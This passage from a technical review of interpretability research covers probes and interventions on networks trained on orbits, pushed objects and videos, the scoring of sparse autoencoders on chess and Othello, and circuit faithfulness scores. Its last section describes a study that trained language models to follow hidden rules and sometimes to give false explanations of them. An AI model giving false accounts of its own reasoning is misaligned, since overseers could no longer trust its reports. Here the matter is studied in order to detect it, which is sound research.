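The third fluid simulation, of a supernova, shows the opposite danger. None of the networks predicted the explosion well. A single linear probe on the frozen activations never had a correlation much above 0.2, and its average error was about 140 per cent. More flexible probes on frozen activations did better, probably because they could perform more of the calculation. A nonlinear probe reached a correlation of 0.48, and a separate linear probe at each time step reached 0.64. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18.3 per cent and raised the correlation to 0.71. But fine-tuning had taught the network to calculate the energy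 from the labelled examples, so these figures alone would wrongly suggest that it had learned the physics of the explosion.

Fine-tuning a network with random weights on the same examples, as Vafa and colleagues did in Othello, would help to expose this mistake.

### Decoding without editing

None of the three groups edited the orbital network's activations to see whether its predicted path would change. Vafa and colleagues looked only at outputs, before and after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, and Internò and colleagues combined probes with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a kind of intervention because it changes the weights, but it does not test whether the original network uses the force to predict positions.

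Researchers have made such edits in other physical domains. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) studies a weight on a spring, whose next position and velocity can be computed by multiplying the current ones by a fixed matrix. It reports correlational and causal evidence that transformers use this method. *Physics Steering* (2025) adds directions for physical features to the activations of Walrus, a large model trained on physics simulations, to test whether they control its predictions. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), pushing the activations along a probe's direction could make a ball roll right instead of left in all three video generators tested.

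The same approach would work for the network with a context of 100 positions. An experimenter could change the represented eccentricity without changing the input and see whether the predicted path follows the corresponding ellipse. If it does, the ellipse readout is faithful. If the path changes only when the experimenter edits the force, the network is computing something closer to Newton's account, even though the ellipse is easier to read.

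### Tasks that separate the accounts

More data of the same kind may not help to choose between two accounts. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an example with two different laws. In one, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, and in the other it grows in proportion to the distance. In units where both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, an object at that distance with a sideways speed of 1 follows exactly the same circle under both laws, so even an endless, perfect recording of its motion cannot identify the law.

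Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 immediately distinguishes the two laws, because its acceleration is 1/4 under one and 2 under the other. Yuan and Liu calculate that, with noisy measurements, the chance of choosing the wrong law is 24.5 per cent after one release and 0.3 per cent after 16. The chance stays at 50 per cent no matter how many times the circular orbit is repeated.

Kepler's and Newton's accounts are harder to separate because they agree on every undisturbed orbit around the sun, so the experimenter has to disturb the planet. If a sudden push changes its velocity halfway through a recording, a network that computes the force from the latest positions needs only two observations after the push to continue correctly, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole record will mix the old orbit with the new one until the earlier positions leave its context. A second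 heavy body would be a harder test. The forces from the two bodies add up, but the planet no longer follows a fixed ellipse, so a network trained on single suns would have to combine what it had learned in a new way.

Training can also encourage a model to learn a particular physical quantity. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a planetary transformer that learned to predict angular momentum as well as the next token. Its forecasts improved, even though the component that outputs angular momentum isn't used to generate them. The paper also reports progress in learning forces, including force directions that remained useful when the orbit's eccentricity or the star's mass changed. Testing under changed conditions can show whether a rule works beyond the training orbits or only fits them, which higher accuracy on the training orbits cannot show.

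## Simulated objects: what can be decoded and what forecasts depend on

A planet's path reveals little about its mass. But when objects push and hit each other, their hidden properties affect the motion at certain moments. For example, two balls that look alike may differ in weight, and an observer can't tell until something hits them.

Images of a physical scene, unlike a list of moves in ordinary Othello or chess, may leave out part of the state. Researchers therefore have to check whether the observations reveal a quantity before they conclude that a network has failed to capture it. The quantities are also continuous, so a network can respond to a change in mass in the right direction but too weakly, which a count of legal moves would not detect.

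A simulator makes up for these difficulties because it can replay a scene from the same starting point, with the same pushes but one parameter changed. The difference between the two runs is the effect of changing that parameter. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) applies this idea to video generators. The two generated videos should differ where the simulated runs differ and match everywhere else.

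### PokeWorld

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built PokeWorld, a flat arena in which a simulated robot finger pushes one object. The object always looks the same, but its mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k change from episode to episode. Away from the walls, its velocity v follows

m dv/dt = f − γmv,

where the contact force f has strength k d^(3/2) and d is the overlap between finger and object. When the object glides freely, its speed falls as v(0)e^(−γt), whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a push changes the speed. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the peak in contact force, and hardly affects the object's path.

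At each step, a network receives a small grey image and the force command sent to the finger. Some networks also receive the finger's position and velocity and a touch signal that records the contact force. Each network turns an image into a vector and learns to predict the vectors, not the pixels, 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also predict the finger's motion or the touch signal. The networks are never given values for mass, drag or stiffness during training.

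Tan and colleagues then measured three things for each parameter:

- *Recovery* shows whether the observations reveal the parameter. A separate network learns to predict it from 16 steps of raw observations, with the true values as labels.
- *Readout* is the R² of a linear probe on the frozen network's activations.
- *Forecast dependence* compares how the network's forecast and the simulator's outcome change with the parameter.

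The last measurement uses the slope ratio

S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the simulated outcome).

Both slopes come from regressing on the parameter while controlling for the current state and the other parameters. S is 1 when the forecast depends on the parameter as the physics does, and 0 when it does not depend on the parameter.

Suppose an object is gliding at a speed of 0.5. Over the next 16 steps (0.8 seconds), it travels 0.275 units if its drag is 1 and 0.152 if its drag is 3, a drop of 0.123. A network that forecasts 0.240 and 0.178 predicts a drop of 0.062, about half the true drop, so its slope ratio is about 0.5. Forecasts of 0.20 and 0.22 give a ratio of about −0.16, which is negative because the forecast distance grows with drag. The ratio measures how forecasts respond to drag, and a constant error doesn't change it, so forecasts of 0.225 and 0.102 give a ratio of 1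 even though both are 0.05 too short.

### Stiffness becomes readable when the network predicts touch

The table gives the readout on episodes with contact between finger and object.

| Inputs besides the commands | Targets besides future image vectors | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
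| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Recovery from all the inputs* | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The network in the second row receives the whole touch signal, yet probes, including nonlinear ones, find no stiffness in the network. The network in the fourth row never receives touch but has to predict it, and its stiffness readout is 0.43. The difference comes from the training loss. Stiffness barely changes where the object goes, so tracking it hardly lowers the loss of a network that predicts only images. The contact force does depend on stiffness. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

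The recovery scores show only what one particular network achieved, so a low score may reflect a poor choice of inputs, although a high one proves that the information is there. That network could not recover stiffness from images and commands alone (−0.03), yet the network in the fourth row, which has the same sources, has a readout of 0.43. This is probably because the recovery network received only the object's track from the images, while the other network's images also showed how the finger rebounded.

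The prediction horizon matters in a similar way, because velocity hardly affects the next image but strongly affects the image 16 steps later. In one comparison of networks that see only images, adding the two longer horizons raised the readout of velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

### Drag: weak readout with the right forecasts, and the reverse

Drag is hard to infer during contact, but on pure glides the recovery score is 0.99. The readout of drag from the full network (the last network row in the table) is better on glides than during contact, though still well below 0.99. Even so, the network's forecast glides shorten with increasing drag at almost the correct rate, with a slope ratio of 1.04, although they are somewhat too short overall.

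A weak linear readout and a correct forecast are compatible. In this network, the forecast position is a weighted sum of the activations plus a term for the finger's commands. The distance an object will glide in time T is

v(1 − e^(−γT)) / γ,

which is its speed v multiplied by a factor that depends on drag. The activations can therefore contain this distance in linear form without containing drag in linear form, because a probe would have to divide by the speed to isolate the drag. Linear probes for disc colour in Othello-GPT failed for a similar reason. A nonlinear probe on pure glides could test this explanation. The nonlinear probes that Tan and colleagues report are for episodes with contact.

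The ratio of 1.04 also applies only once the object has been gliding. In another test, where the finger withdraws just after pushing the object, the same network's slope ratio is between −0.06 and −0.01 in three training runs. The network may be continuing a slowdown already present in its input, without storing drag as a lasting property of the object. Contact also provides less information about drag, which could explain part of the failure.

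Tan and colleagues produced the opposite mismatch by training a network to make the parameters readable. For drag, they added a training target, the change in the logarithm of the speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ on a free glide. They describe the resulting readout on glides as almost perfect, but the forecast distance grows with drag when it should shrink. An appendix table lists lower readouts, 0.82 for this network and 0.13 for the earlier one, apparently from different test episodes. Unlike the earlier network, this one also receives the object's position and velocity directly and has a different forecasting component, so the added target may not be what reversed the relation between drag and forecast distance.

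A fairer comparison keeps those features the same:

| Measurement | Ordinary targets | Parameter targets added | True parameters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness: readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag: readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
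| Drag: slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The added targets made drag much easier to decode but hardly changed how the forecasts respond to it. Even the network that received the true drag responded only about half as strongly as the simulator. The results for stiffness are better, probably because peak force is one of the quantities the network learns to predict.

To find out whether the activations or the forecasting component was at fault, Tan and colleagues froze the networks and trained new forecasting components for the push test. They measured the error in the predicted effect of the push on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 means predicting no effect. On the network with parameter targets, a component trained to predict future image vectors had an error of 0.34, and supplying the true parameters reduced this only to 0.33. A component trained directly on the push's effect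 had an error of 0.19 without the true parameters, and its slope ratio for mass was 0.60, compared with 0.18. The activations therefore contained information about mass that a forecast could use, but components trained with the usual objective left much of it unused.

The same experiment on the network with ordinary targets also gave an error of 0.19, but a slope ratio of only 0.06. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on average even when only one uses the object's mass in its forecasts.

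Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, found a related gap in simulated robot manipulation. Training a network to output the physical state made that state easier to decode, but did not make the network's activations easier to forecast or improve its control of the robot. Training it to predict future images and future physical states from each other improved both. The drift of a newly trained forecaster fell from 0.361 to 0.104, and the robot's success rate rose from 53.6 to 78.2 per cent.

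### What the real-robot test replicates

Tan and colleagues repeated part of the PokeWorld study on RH20T, a dataset of camera and force-sensor recordings from real robots. They trained four networks on one robot's recordings and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. RH20T has no labels for the objects' mass, drag or stiffness, so the researchers probed the networks for the force at the robot's wrist, both at the current moment and 0.4 seconds later.

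| Inputs | Targets besides future image vectors | Current force | Future force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Images | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Images, pose, force | None | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Images, pose, force | Untrained network | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The test replicates the finding that receiving a sensor's signal does not keep it readable unless the network also has to predict it. It does not replicate the finding that predicting a signal without receiving it is enough, because the second network failed. It also does not test hidden parameters or forecast dependence. Force is an input here, and a probe reads it best from the network with random weights. Training on images alone removed information that was already readable, and adding force as a target preserved it. For future force, however, training raised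 the score from 0.38 to 0.47.

The untrained network's score of 0.91 would look impressive without the comparison. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that an untrained network can score highly even when the input hides the state in a complicated form. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 features. They therefore also predict the activations from the numbers. At a width of 1,024 features, the numbers explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in a random network's activations, but 78 or 99 per cent in trained networks, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. This reverse test can distinguish trained from random networks when a probe cannot, but it does not show what the later layers use.

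### Decoding physics from video models

Video models are much larger than the PokeWorld networks. Most of their training data has no exact labels, so researchers show them simulated videos. Many video generators use *diffusion*, in which a network starts from noise and removes it step by step. To probe such a network, researchers can add noise to a simulated video and record the network's activations as it removes the noise.

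*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* applies this method to rolling, colliding and thrown objects in three generators. Linear probes recover speed, direction, momentum and gravity, mostly from the small part of the activations that corresponds to the object's place in the image. The gravity result is the clearest evidence that the network computes something, because gravity can't be determined from a single position. At one moment of the video, gravity can be decoded from the network's compressed input images with an R² of 0.07 to 0.12, and from the activations with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81.

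Jain and Wu (2026), in *RIGIDBENCH*, reached a less favourable result with Wan 2.2, a later version of one of those generators. Their 5,000 simulated clips show everyday objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding in realistic rooms. The linear probes' R² for position, averaged over 30 layers and five noise levels, was 0.709, compared with 0.388 in a random network. Position was the only continuous quantity that the probes recovered strongly. Their R² was 0.10 for the direction of contact surfaces, 0.02 for orientation, about 0 for acceleration, −0.10 for rotation speed and −14.96 for velocity.

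A score of −14.96 is far worse than always guessing the average velocity, so what these probes learned failed badly on new clips. Nonlinear probes scored about 0 on average and 0.28 at best. The network may still hold information about motion in another form. The two studies use different models, scenes and target definitions. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* mostly uses simple scenes and averages over the whole clip for quantities that stay constant. Jain and Wu require each object's velocity at each moment, in scenes with up to four moving objects.

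The benchmark also compares generated videos with the simulator's continuation of the same first frame. Across eight models, those whose frames looked more like the simulator's tended to have larger errors in the objects' paths (a correlation of 0.89). A video can closely resemble the simulator's even if its objects follow the wrong paths, because most of the picture is static background.

### Where interventions matter

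In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed three video generators for information about whether a scene is physically possible. In an impossible scene, an object might vanish or change shape. Linear probes averaged 81.27 per cent accuracy on one model, while probes on the compressed input performed at chance. On simulated throws, the probes recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99.

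Plausibility was easiest to read in the middle or later part of each network, at blocks 22, 21 and 17. Esmati and colleagues then added noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video, and measured how much less plausible the result was. The most sensitive blocks were near the start in all three models, and also near the end in one of them. An experimenter who chose where to intervene by the highest probe score would therefore have missed the blocks where noise reduced plausibility most.

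This does not show that the early blocks represent physics, because noise in an early block disturbs everything that later blocks compute, including the shapes and textures of objects. The plausibility measure is also a probe, and it might respond to a distorted picture as well as to impossible motion.

More selective interventions give firmer results. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied networks that encode videos without generating them. Speed was readable from the early layers, but direction of motion and plausibility became readable only about a third of the way through. At that depth, some attention heads combine information from neighbouring places and moments. Suppressing this local attention reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to as little as 0.14, and accuracy for plausibility from 78.3 to as little as 51.9 per cent.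 Accuracy at recognising objects in still images fell by at most 3.4 points, so the damage was fairly specific to motion.

Joseph and colleagues' finding is compatible with Esmati and colleagues', because the first concerns the layers where the information first appears and the second concerns those where it is easiest to read. Joseph and colleagues also found that direction occupies many dimensions. When they moved the activations along one probe direction, the error was still more than 80 degrees, but moving them along all the probe directions reduced it to less than half a degree. These readings came from a decoder, so the experiment does not show that the network's own predictions would have changed.

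Jain and Wu tested whether the generator itself uses the directions that encode position. When they removed those directions, between 23 and 50 dimensions out of 3,072, the denoising loss rose by 0.602. Removing the same number of random directions raised it by 0.012, and removing other directions with as much variance raised it by 0.023. The network therefore depends on the position directions, but they may also carry the general layout of the scene, since the edit affected the whole picture and not only the object. The increase in loss also does not show that changing the object's represented position would move it.

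Changing a quantity and checking the resulting video is harder. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, attempts to steer quantities other than a ball's rolling direction failed, and high probe scores did not predict how well steering would work. At low noise, probes on the generator Open-Sora were about as good as those on the other generators for most quantities, but they transferred poorly to changed scenes, and edits to the ball's rolling direction were least effective in Open-Sora.

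### Editing a continuous position

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, compared a board game with a continuous world by training networks of the same design on Othello and on Rayworld. In Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines, and the network sees only a one-dimensional picture of them. The picture does not show depth directly, and one disc can hide the other. Linear probes recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.87.

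The researchers then edited the activations to move one disc, and compared the network's next frame with the simulator's frame after the same change. On their scale, −1 means the prediction matches the original scene and +1 means it matches the edited one. Edits with linear probes scored +0.82 in Othello but −0.10 in Rayworld. After an edit, the probe's readout could match the new position exactly while the predicted frame hardly changed.

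Another method worked in both worlds, scoring +0.81 in Othello and +0.59 in Rayworld. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network to produce activations from the simulator's state, then overwrote a layer with those activations. Decoding the intermediate layers showed that the Rayworld network gradually builds the next frame, and that the overwriting works by supplying a partly built one. In the notation used for the Othello square D5, the probe gives an accurate R for the disc's position, but there may be no separate N for it to match.

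Probes can also succeed where edits fail when the quantity is discrete. The researchers trained a network on a version of Othello with the usual rule for legal moves but no flipping, where every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern. The network never needs to represent a disc's colour separately, because the square alone determines it. A probe reads every colour perfectly, even from a random network, but every edit fails.

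Brodjian and colleagues reasoned that a network would form a more usable state if its task required one. They showed each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint and had the network compute its activations before it received the next viewpoint, so a picture drawn for one viewpoint would be of little use for another. In a version with eight rays, this raised the score of the linear edits from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the part of the network that draws the frame had access to the whole history.

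## Scoring interpretability methods against known answers

The experiments described so far mostly use known answers to find out what a network represents. Researchers can also use known answers to compare interpretability methods. A sparse autoencoder is hard to grade on a language model because nobody has a list of the features it should find. For a network trained on chess games, researchers can derive much of that list from the rules. In some small networks, researchers know the whole mechanism because they built it in.

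### How much of the board an autoencoder finds

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and Karvonen's 8-layer chess network, over 500 on each, all using the activations after the sixth layer. They listed yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours on 64 squares). For chess they also listed strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

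A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, so it can serve as a detector. Its precision for a property is the share of positions with the feature on that have the property. Its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Karvonen and colleagues defined two scores for a whole autoencoder:

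- *Coverage* takes the best F1 that any single feature reaches for each property, and averages these values over all the properties.
- *Board reconstruction* uses 1,000 games to find every feature that is at least 95 per cent precise for some property. In another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property holds whenever one of its features is on, and computes the F1 of the resulting board.

The table gives the best results for piece positions.

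| Score | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage because an autoencoder may split a property among several features. Suppose four features each detect a knight on f3 in a different kind of position, and each kind makes up a quarter of the positions with a knight there. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4, and the property adds only 0.4 to coverage. Together the four features detect every knight on f3, so reconstruction is perfect.

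Autoencoders with 8,192 features did better on the two board scores than those with 4,096, even though both sizes did equally well on the usual measures. Those measures are how few features are active at once and how well the network still predicts when the autoencoder's output replaces its activations.

The Othello coverage of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code averages over 192 properties but always scores 64 of them, the ones for empty squares, as zero. The maximum is therefore 128/192, or 0.667, and 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78 on the other 128 properties. The linear probe's 0.99 is above this maximum, so it must come from a different calculation, and the true gap between the two methods is smaller than the one in the table.

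An early report that Cao and colleagues cite was much more discouraging. Its autoencoder found only 9 of the 180 board features that linear probes could find in an Othello network, and all nine detected only whether a square was empty. Changing the autoencoder and the layer later raised the number to 33. But the network had trained on only 640,000 games and predicted illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time, and the autoencoder had 1,024 features. The report also counted only features that were good detectors on their own, so its measure is closer to coverage than to reconstruction.

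Later work has used the board scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, with mixed results. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between its new design and four older ones when about 150 or fewer features were active at once. With more active features, the new design did worse, possibly because the chess network's activations have only 512 dimensions.

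Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found large differences among eight designs. With default settings, the average number of active features ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, which would have made any comparison meaningless, so they chose versions with roughly 220 each. Reconstruction still varied from 0.464 to 0.938.

Researchers now also use the scores to select autoencoders. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess network that imitates players of different strengths, used 93 labelled chess concepts to check its autoencoders, because reconstructing the activations accurately does not show whether the features capture the structure of the game.

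### Features that are not on the list

Both scores compare an autoencoder's features with a list of true statements about the board. In the notation used for the Othello square D5, they compare R with W and leave out N, the value the network uses. An autoencoder can therefore lose points for faithfully recovering the network's categories if those categories are missing from the list.

Othello-GPT, for example, represents discs as "mine" and "yours", so scoring its features against black and white labels would have made good features look poor. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" always means white. They could do this only because earlier work had found the right labels. They acknowledge that the scores depend on researchers' preconceptions.

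Other categories may be less familiar. In the early report with 9 of 180 features, one feature was active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. This pattern is clear and may matter for finding lines of discs to trap, but the feature doesn't detect any single square well, so it would score poorly against a list of single squares.

The comparison with linear probes is also unfair to autoencoders, because a probe learns from the same kind of labels that the score uses and an autoencoder never sees them. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers autoencoders for Othello-GPT, arguing that linear probes mainly find what is useful for classification. But the list only partly explains the low coverage. Editing the representation of a single square changes Othello-GPT's moves, so an autoencoder that fails to represent the contents of squares has missed information the network uses.

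Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reversed the test by looking for a combination of properties to match each feature, instead of a feature to match each property. His six-layer network played Othello on a six-by-six board, and 99.62 per cent of its top predictions were legal. He trained sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, which are similar but reproduce the computation of part of a layer instead of an activation vector. He fitted a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to each feature, using about 700 properties of the board and the move history.

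The share of autoencoder features that matched a tree almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99, fell from 35.8 per cent in the first layer to 6.8 per cent in the last. For transcoder features, it fell from 58.1 to 1.8 per cent. To test whether the trees were too simple, Zhang also tried combinations of 100 trees. Neither single trees nor combinations reached an F1 of 0.9 for 20.0 per cent of the autoencoder features and 13.1 per cent of the transcoder features. He concluded that the list of properties was the main limitation.

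These features could be useful categories that nobody has thought to list or artefacts of the autoencoder. Results from the last layer's transcoder suggest that many imperfectly described features matter. About 800 features were needed to keep its predictions at least 99.5 per cent legal. Of those, 494 had an F1 above 0.9, but only two were above 0.99.

Interventions can test features without a complete list of them. In one position, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, for the move just played and for a different move. The probability of a reply legal only after the different move rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent, while the total for replies legal only after the real move fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses both features. However, all six of his interventions come from a single game, and he chose features whose meaning was already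 clear. Unlabelled features are harder to test because nobody can predict what changing them should do.

### Programs compiled into networks

A list of board properties describes what a network might represent, but not how it computes its output. Researchers need networks with known mechanisms to test methods that look for circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to make such networks.

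The first is Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023. A programmer writes a short program in a language whose operations, such as "find all earlier positions that contain the same letter" or "count them", match those of a transformer. Tracr then calculates weights that carry them out, giving each variable its own directions in the activations. The mechanism is known exactly because the weights aren't trained.

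The resulting networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, their variables don't overlap, and they contain nothing that the program doesn't need. A method could do well on them because they are unusually tidy.

InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a compromise. Its networks learn their weights by gradient descent, but the training forces them to follow a given circuit. In outline, it works like this:

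1. Assign each variable of a known program to a component of a small transformer.
2. Run the transformer on two inputs and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second.
3. Run the program on the same inputs and swap the corresponding variable. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.
4. Also penalise it if swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output.

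The weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the way the computation is divided among the components is still artificial. Geng and colleagues call these networks semi-synthetic and say their mechanisms are less complex than those learned from ordinary text.

Even a known mechanism can be hard to write down in a standard form. InterpBench defines its circuits by their components, whereas Geng and colleagues needed the connections between components. The benchmark's diagram of one circuit shows 30 connections, but to reproduce the circuit's behaviour exactly, they had to keep all 587 outgoing connections from its components.

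### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Circuit researchers usually test a proposed circuit by replacing all signals from outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The replacements may be activations from a different prompt, average activations or zeros. A common score is

F(S) = −average of KL(p_M ‖ p_S),

where p_M is the full network's probability distribution over answers, p_S is the distribution when only the circuit S is intact, and KL measures how much the second differs from the first. The best possible score is 0.

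In this literature, "faithfulness" means this score. That is narrower than the sense used so far, in which a faithful readout matches what the network represents and uses. A circuit might get a perfect score even if it reproduces the network's outputs by a different route.

Geng and colleagues asked whether the score even identifies the circuit that better reproduces the network's behaviour. They measured this by the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full network, except for one task, where they counted correct answers. They say the score *misranks* two circuits of equal size if it is higher for the one that does worse on the new prompts.

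They used ten InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name, for which earlier researchers had proposed circuits. In the first experiment, they made rival circuits by swapping some connections in the known or published circuit for others. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of rivals in the language-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent in InterpBench.

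The known mechanism did not always get the better score. In one InterpBench task, the planted circuit gave the same answer as the network 99.89 per cent of the time. When zeros were used as replacement values, the score ranked this circuit and a rival in the wrong order in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. On average, the circuit with the better score matched 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers.

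They then compared circuits produced by four automatic discovery methods. ACDC removes connections whose replacement has little effect. EAP estimates these effects from gradients, and EAP-IG does so more carefully. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often the score misranked two circuits from the same method in the language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in matching answers per misranking, in percentage points.

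| Discovery method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Two other versions of the score gave similar error rates in the first column's setting, so the choice of formula is not the main problem.

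The figures in the first column, 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, overstate the problem. The average loss is less than two points, measured on 100 prompts with three sets of replacements each, so many of the pairs are nearly tied and chance could account for some of the reversals. The score also compares whole probability distributions, while the measure of behaviour uses only the final answer, so the two can reasonably give different results for similar circuits. These explanations account less well for the large losses with zeros.

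Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. A circuit's components normally receive signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals changes the inputs to the components being tested. One circuit may then score higher than another because it performs better on the unusual inputs, even though it reproduces the network's normal behaviour less well.

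To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts. Without changing the circuits, they restored some of the original signals from outside them, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough.

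The test shows that the rankings depend on the replaced signals, often on only a few of them. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because a search with 50 attempts per pair might also overturn many correct rankings. Running the search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often this happens. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit would not have computed on its own.

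The measure of behaviour that Geng and colleagues use to judge the score can be distorted in the same way as the score itself. A circuit cannot run without some input from the rest of the network, so they also measured its answers with activations from other prompts in place of the missing signals.

### Planted rules in language models

Researchers often look for circuits and features so that they can predict what a model will do. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested whether access to a model's internals helps predict its behavior when the model's own explanations are missing or false. They trained 720 versions of the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules.

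Each decision is about a case with ten fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on its brand, colour, price and other fields. The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, another third learned to explain them with a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

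An AI agent then had to predict a model's decisions. It received ten cases with the model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability tool for the same cases. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from this material, and another language model applied the rule to 90 new cases. All the agents based on language models worked this way, so differences in their results should come from the tools.

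This design addresses a common confusion. If an agent with a tool predicts well, it may simply have learned the rule from the examples or from the model's explanation. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(I / 2),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond the examples, the explanation and the new case itself. If the tool adds no information, the gain must be zero.

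The first three columns of numbers give prediction accuracy. The last gives the F1 score, in per cent, for how well the proposed rule named the right fields in models without explanations.

| Help besides the ten examples | No explanations | Correct explanations | False explanations | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7 |
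| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2 |

When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked better than any tool. When they weren't, only the two gradient-based methods helped. Both estimate how much each field affects the decision, and relevance patching is a refinement of the other, simpler method. The autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, were no better than the examples alone.

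Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the scores that some tools assign to the fields. Whether a field belongs to the hidden rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching scores and 19 per cent for gradients, but at most about 2 per cent for the other tools they analysed. Logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. Probes differ from interventions in the same way, because a probe can detect information that a model represents but doesn't use. For example, a model that reads a description of a car represents its colour, even if the colour has no effect on the decision.

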